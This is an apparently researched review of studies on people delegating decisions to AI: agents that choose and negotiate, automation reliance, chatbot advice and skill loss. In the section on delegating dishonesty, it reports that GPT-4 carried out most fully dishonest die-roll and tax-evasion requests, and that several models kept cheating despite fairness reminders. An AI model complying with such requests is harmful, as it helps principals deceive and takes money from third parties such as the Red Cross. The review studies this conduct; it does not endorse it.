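| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Tossing a coin would succeed 50% of the time, so most of the AI's success came from choosing as people in general do. Information about the individual added only six to nine percentage points. Two past choices from the more difficult pairs were as useful as everything the person had written.

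The problem seems to be how people write instructions, since AI-written ones worked better with the same model. But the AI's instructions were also more than six times as long, so some people may have stopped writing too soon. Instructions worked particularly badly for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Under this theory, people can dislike risk, but their preference between two lotteries should not change when both chances of winning are divided by the same number. Someone who breaks this rule might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, even though both chances have been divided by four. People can show such a preference through their choices more easily than they can describe it.

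Even when given all 13 choices, the AI chose differently from the person about a quarter of the time. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices did about as well, matching the person 75% of the time, so the AI was not obviously making poor use of the information. People also do not always choose the same way twice, which limits how closely any proxy can match them.

Participants also chose which of the two AIs would act for them. Among those for whom one AI did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most chose the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

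When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Someone who switched from one model to the other could therefore get different decisions from the same information.

### Agents that bargain for people

In a negotiation, the result also depends on the other side's agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that bargained for them as buyers or sellers, and compared the agents' deals with those of people who bargained directly. The agents' deals varied at least as much. The researchers paired each agent with different opponents and found that its results depended as much on who had written its instructions as on shared information or code, and often more. The writers' personality traits affected how the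 agents behaved, although the agents had no access to the writers' characteristics.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality (abstract excerpted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025). Delegating might increase what a poor haggler who writes clearly can achieve, and reduce it for a good haggler who writes vague instructions.

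In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and could not step in or approve deals once trading began. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

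The company also ran three copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each employee's agent was equally likely to be based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a median price of $12.

The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by the two models at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the fair midpoint. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of these markets and the stronger one in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily arise by chance. This was a small pilot with volunteers from the company that makes the models. But the problem is general, because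 a person who sees only their own deal can't know what a better agent would have got.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices, which seems to conflict with Imas and colleagues' results. The two findings can be reconciled because an asking price is also an instruction, and apparently a more useful one than "negotiate hard". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview.

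### Delegating dishonesty

An agent that does what its principal wants will sometimes do things the principal would not do in person. Köbis and colleagues studied this with a task in which people see ten die rolls and earn one cent for each point they report, so they can earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a program in one of three ways.

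| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. The first experiment assigned people at random, so the results are unlikely to be due only to dishonest people choosing the machine.

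Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without spelling it out. The dial fits this explanation well, because when someone turned it towards profit, the program altered rolls at random until they added up to a higher total, and the person never picked a false number. The result for explicit rules fits less well, and the researchers had not expected it. Telling a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one is as plain a lie as reporting the six oneself, yet about a quarter of people gave dishonest rules. Delegating seems to have made some people less honest even when they had to state exactly what they wanted.

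The figure for the dial depends partly on how cheating was defined. The dial had seven settings, and only the setting at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who moved it by one notch counted as a partial cheat. But the differences between the methods also appeared when the researchers compared the numbers reported, and many people turned the dial all the way to profit.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die-roll task, they did not ask machine agents to cheat significantly more than human agents. In a second task, they had to declare earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

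Human and machine agents differed much more. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%, respectively. The models tested are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

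Because the machine followed instructions, it gave its principal more reach and authority than a human proxy would have. A human proxy who refuses to cheat limits the principal's agency, but the refusal may benefit others. In the tax task, every undeclared dollar left less for the Red Cross.

Delegating to people can also make principals less generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals tended to choose agents who would give the least to others. The paper itself reports that delegating to machines increased prosocial behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People who commit in advance may be less likely to hold back when others hesitate. Whether delegation makes people behave worse therefore depends on the task as well as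 the machine.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the language models refuse to cheat. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still mostly cheated on request after either a general reminder about fairness or a message that called misreporting the rolls dishonest. Adding an explicit prohibition on misreporting the rolls to the end of the user's message worked best. Such a prohibition covers only one task, so somebody would have to anticipate each kind of dishonest request and write a separate prohibition.

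## Experiments on checking and effort when the machine is usually right

Unlike people who knowingly delegate a task, people who rely on a machine formally keep the final say, but they may stop using it without noticing. The checking model described earlier predicts that they will stop once the machine's errors become rare enough. Researchers test such predictions by giving people a machine that is sometimes wrong and measuring how much effort they make and how many errors they miss.

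### The lumberjack effect

Engineering psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more within a stage or took on a later stage. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance, which is +1 if performance always rose with automation and −1 if it always fell.

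While the machine worked, people performed better with more automation (an average correlation of +0.51). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34). Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Six of the experiments compared systems that only supported the analysis of information with systems that also supported the choice of action. The correlations in these six were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, but not all six tested a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from very few experiments.

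A breakdown is easier to notice than a wrong answer. In the meta-analysis, people who followed bad advice, or who missed a problem because the machine raised no alarm, counted as lacking situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what the system is doing. More automation reduced awareness in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, made no difference in four and increased it in two. Because these results were mixed, the evidence on checking was weaker than the evidence on taking over. Most of the participants were students.

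Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator. The operators ran test procedures on a nuclear power plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not make them significantly worse at handling faults, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers cannot deduce from experimental data how people will perform in them.

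In reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pointed out in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulated fault was a valve that failed to close, while the computer support kept working. The experiment therefore showed that a working tool does not stop experts from dealing with a fault elsewhere, which is consistent with the lumberjack model. They also noted that operators' awareness was measured by asking them which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

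Given the point about the valve, this experiment doesn't refute the model. But evidence from experts is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect holds in complex workplaces is an open question.

### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Athey and colleagues' model predicted that people would make less effort as their AI improved, perhaps so much less that a worse AI would give better results. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, hired for an hour each through a freelancing platform. Each recruiter judged which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications used data from an international OECD test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was.

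Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no tool or one of three tools that recommended whom to interview. Recruiters with a tool read in the instructions how often it was right, then tried it on eight practice applications with feedback. The results below cover the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The score in the fourth column also accounts for confidence, and is highest for confident right answers and lowest for confident wrong ones.

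| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Right over 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters did better with the 75% tool than with the 85% tool. The one-percentage-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference in the score is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis), but it may mean that recruiters with the weaker tool better judged how sure to be, not that they were right more often.

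Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool, but about as long as those with no tool. The gap arose because the weaker tool made recruiters spend about 50% longer, not because the better tool reduced their effort. This doesn't fit Athey and colleagues' model, in which people work hardest when they have no machine at all. Perhaps recruiters take time to question a recommendation they know to be doubtful. They didn't open significantly more of each application, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already read.

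Recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Instead, they rejected about 26% of its recommendations and were right 74% of the time. About 18 of every 100 decisions were therefore mistaken rejections and about 8 were corrections, so their main problem was overruling good advice. Recruiters with the near-perfect tool rejected 15% of its recommendations, although they had been told it was over 99% accurate. The estimates of mistaken rejections and corrections are rough, because the same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe.

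The experiment is therefore evidence for both halves of the bidirectional hypothesis. A better tool took over more of the decisions, and people limited its influence, which made their results somewhat worse. More experienced recruiters seem to have limited it more. They gained less from the near-perfect tool than less experienced recruiters did, and more from the 75% tool, though neither difference is large compared with its margin of error.

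Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with the 85% tool did slightly better than those with none, though the difference could be due to chance.

### A chatbot with hidden errors

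The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew how reliable their tool was, but people who ask a chatbot a question generally have to guess. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, recreated this uncertainty with seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

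Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as much as they liked and then type any answer. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The pooled analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 trials.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 had no chatbot, and the other 238 could use one, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows how often people solved the problems in this experiment and in the third, which added payment and feedback for some participants. The last two columns include problems on which people could have consulted the chatbot but didn't.

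| Share of problems solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but keep thinking. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. People were more likely to follow its errors if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

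The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the problems overall, against 46% without it. It thus raised their accuracy by about 5 points and their confidence by about 12. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every problem, and they were about as sure of their answers when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. In terms of the five measures, access to the chatbot increased what people could get done, on average, but made them judge their own knowledge less accurately.

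The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. A reliable chatbot would therefore more than make up for the lost time, but an unreliable one would leave people with less than half as many correct answers as they would get without it.

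In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants $0.20 for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery for $20 and told them immediately whether they were right. This group overruled 42.3% of the machine's wrong answers that they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

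Even so, wrong answers hurt their performance at least as much. Without payment or feedback, people solved 12 percentage points fewer problems when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. With payment and feedback, the gap was 19 points, because performance improved more without the chatbot than with a wrong one. Each person faced only one problem without the chatbot, so the widening may be chance, but nothing suggests that the gap closed. The experiment also can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, since the same people got both.

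The figure of roughly 80% of wrong answers followed covers only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot, and many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Accuracy was only 45.8% without a chatbot, and its fall to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong is a better guide to how much harm the wrong answers did. People who followed a wrong answer may also have thought about the problem. Someone who worked it out, reached the tempting answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would still count as having surrendered.

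### Advice that is almost always wrong

People who can't solve a problem can also say that they don't know, an option that Shaw and Nave didn't study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, made this their main measure in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

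In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat with stored wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined. In the fourth and fifth of these experiments, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. The fifth also displayed the model's answer automatically.

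| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice always shown, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. Under the payment rule, those who could request advice lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without AI. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people who were not paid for accuracy rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

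Payment changed people's behaviour a little. With reminders of the payment rule, they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they declined to answer slightly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but found no significant evidence of this in any of three experiments.

They interpret the results as showing that people with AI had a lower threshold for deciding they knew enough to answer. This is plausible, but their measure also counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer. Some people without AI may have skipped questions to avoid the effort, while similar people with AI could simply copy its answer. That would explain part of the drop in declined answers in the experiments without payment, but it is a less convincing explanation for people who lost money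 by copying.

### When accepting the answer is sensible

Accepting a machine's answer without checking it is often a good policy. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their figures support this. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment, access to the chatbot would improve their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. In most people's experience, chatbots answer short reasoning problems correctly much more often than that.

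The case for deferring is strongest when the machine is better at the task than the person. Suppose that both choose between two options, that the machine is right with probability a and the person with probability h, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right with probability

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

A recruiter who is right 72% of the time and disagrees with the 85% tool should expect the tool to be right 69% of the time. The actual results were close to this. Recruiters rejected 26 of every 100 recommendations, and about 18 of those rejections were mistakes. With the 75% tool the figure is 54%, so overruling it reduces accuracy only slightly. A recruiter who wants to be right should overrule the better tool only with a special reason for confidence in that case, such as a qualification the tool seems to have ignored.

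Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out this defence, because nobody could sensibly defer to advice that was almost always wrong. But whether deferring is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe about the source. The procedure, as described, included no warning about the error rate and no feedback that would have revealed it. A participant who had found chatbots reliable on most factual questions had little reason to expect worse here. The newer models they tried were frequently right on all but the hardest of the six questions. The design shows convincingly that people will abandon correct answers for wrong ones, but not that they were careless to do so.

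An experiment can distinguish sensible reliance from carelessness only if it lets people learn how reliable the machine is, as Dell'Acqua's did. It should also record each person's own answer before showing the machine's, so that researchers can tell how the person's answer changed. It should vary how serious errors are and how much effort checking takes. Sensible people check more when errors become more serious or more frequent, or when checking becomes easier, while careless people check no more than before.

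Each of the three studies includes only part of this test, but people mostly responded sensibly. Recruiters spent longer on applications when their tool was less reliable. Shaw and Nave's participants caught more errors when they had money at stake and could see their results. Marcoccia's participants asked for less advice when wrong answers cost them money. These responses count against the idea that people simply stop paying attention. The confidence ratings are better evidence of a problem, because someone who defers to a source of unknown quality has no good reason to be just as sure when it is wrong.

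Authority passes to the machine whether people defer sensibly or out of habit. The distinction matters more if the machine later gets worse or the stakes rise, because people who were relying on it sensibly will then start checking again.

### Whether people and machines together beat the better of the two

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision makes obvious sense if the person and the machine together outperform either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

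When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In tasks that involved making decisions, the combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than in decision tasks, though few experiments had studied creative work.

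The experiments with recruiters, reasoning problems and films fit into the same comparison.

| Experiment | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua, weaker tool | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Dell'Acqua, better tool | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Dell'Acqua, near-perfect tool | 72% | over 99% | 85% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 46% | about 50% | 51% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no payment | 28% | close to 0% | 9% |

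The recruiter results fit the pattern in the meta-analysis, since a better tool widened the gap between what it could do and what people did with it. The film question results don't, because people were far better than the machine, yet did much worse with it than they would have done alone. People can use such an advantage well only if they know they have it, and these participants had no way to find out.

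The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined are also old by the standards of the field. AI now outperforms people at many tasks where it was behind in 2023, so if the pattern has held, a human veto lowers accuracy on more tasks than it used to. Combinations may also do poorly because the person has been given the wrong job. A recruiter who reviews every recommendation has far more chances to overrule good advice than one who reviews only the close calls, where Dell'Acqua's tools made their mistakes. An employer may still want a person to decide every case, for example because somebody has to answer for the result, but with the 85% tool that would have meant about 11 fewer correct decisions in every 100.

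## Tests of what people can do after using the machine

In the experiments on checking, people could consult the machine throughout. To measure retained skill, researchers have to take the machine away or look at work people later do without it. Some studies that did this found that people had learned less or got worse, while others found improvement. One of the best-known declines may not reflect a loss of skill.

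### Exercisers who depend on an instructor

Bandura was writing about human proxies when he warned that a proxy can keep people from building competence. Psychologists have studied this in exercise classes, where the instructor manages everyone's training. In *The Dilemma of Proxy-Agency in Exercise*, Shields compared people who preferred a lot of instructor contact with people who preferred little. Those who wanted more contact were less confident that they could manage their own exercise or cope if the class suddenly ended. Faced with losing the class, they were less likely to choose an activity they would run themselves. They also had less confidence in whatever they chose instead, and found it less satisfying and more difficult.

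These findings fit Bandura's warning, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people who doubt themselves look for an instructor. Shields found that people who preferred more contact had less experience of exercising alone, which is consistent with both explanations. The research also measured confidence more than ability, and someone who dreads training alone may still manage it well.

The proxy's behavior seems to matter too. Bray, Saville and Brawley asked cardiac rehabilitation patients to imagine working with a member of staff. Patients who imagined a supportive person had more confidence in that person than patients who imagined a neutral one, and also more confidence that they could exercise by themselves. An imagined meeting is weak evidence about months of training, but the result suggests that people can gain confidence in a proxy without losing confidence in themselves.

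### Learning something new with AI

Researchers can randomly assign people to use software, which separates its effect from differences between people who choose to use it and those who don't. Without random assignment, they can easily blame AI for effects it didn't cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. It notes that assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

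Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment in maths classes with about 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some with neither. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives these results, compared with pupils who had no AI:

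| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave only hints | 127% more | About the same |

Withholding the answer prevented the harm but didn't help pupils learn more. Those with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI, but did no better on the test. Judged by practice results alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful.

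Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half the participants had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

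Participants with the AI assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test than those without it. They didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, although all 26 completed both, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned by fixing them.

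They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
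| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Participants who asked the assistant only about concepts finished almost as fast as those who handed it the whole task, and scored far higher. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the scores may partly reflect existing differences between them. Someone curious about how a library works will probably ask more questions and remember more of the answers. The groups are also tiny, and the best result comes from two people.

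The experiment may exaggerate how much people would neglect learning in a real job. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible. An employee who expects to use a library for years has more reason to understand it. But participants had to type questions to a chatbot, and some spent minutes deciding what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that write code without such questions.

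Nobody in this experiment knew Trio beforehand, so nobody lost a skill. People with AI learned less than they would have without it, but that matters only if they would otherwise have done the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and others in which AI let consultants without technical training do data science. The consultants could no longer do it once the AI was gone, but they were hardly worse off than before. Wiles and others compare the AI to an "exoskeleton".

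### Whether endoscopists lost a skill they had

Testing whether people lose a skill requires people who already had it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

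Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

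The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they had no record of why the examination took place. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

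The examinations with AI make the drop harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Earlier trials suggested that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues propose that the earlier trials overstated the benefit, because doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without AI. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

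A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that Norway's national registry uses in place of the adenoma detection rate.

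| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. They also found polyps at a higher rate afterwards than before, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using the AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest decline is therefore possible, but probably not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, which is also imprecise (0.53 to 0.89).

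The two studies could both be right if the Polish doctors made less effort rather than lost skill. Three months of using AI on some days seems too short to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, and may have relaxed on both. The Norwegian doctors knew in the last phase that they were on their own again, and effort, unlike a forgotten skill, can return without retraining as soon as people know they need it.

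There is also some evidence of learning. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and others a reassuring signal about the same kind of AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. They compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

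### Go players after AlphaGo

The clearest gains come from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. The following year, programs stronger than any human became available to players. Professionals study with these programs but choose their own moves in tournaments, so tournament records show what they can do unaided.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

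Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and did so with better moves. Before the strong programs appeared, the first move to leave a known sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

Perhaps players had merely memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

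- About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet later moves also improved.
- Players replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

These tests are strong evidence that players did more than memorise, but they don't rule out that AI taught players general principles, which would itself be learning. Something else that changed in 2016 could also explain the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but this comparison and the timing of the improvement together make the programs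 by far the most likely cause. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

### Biases that pass from people to AI and back to people

The Go programs improved people's judgement because the programs' own judgement was excellent. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines what happens when the machine has been trained on people's mistaken judgements. Its main experiment had three stages.

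1. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers. It then classified 65% of new groups as more sad.
3. Fifty new people did the task, first alone and then with the network. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Their own first answers were "more sad" 50% of the time before they met the network, and 61% by the last block of trials.

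The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a training set contains few reliable patterns, a network can predict the answers well by always favoring the more common one. To check this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on correct answers with a 3% bias added, and it showed a 3% bias. When they trained it on random answers with a 3% bias, it classified every group as more sad.

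People in the last stage had learned to see more sadness and weren't simply copying the network, because the researchers counted the answers they gave before seeing its answer. Other participants, who saw answers from people instead, learned no significant bias. The label also affected how much bias people learned. People who believed that the network was a person picked up less of its bias, reaching 55%, and people who believed that human answers came from an AI reached about the same level.

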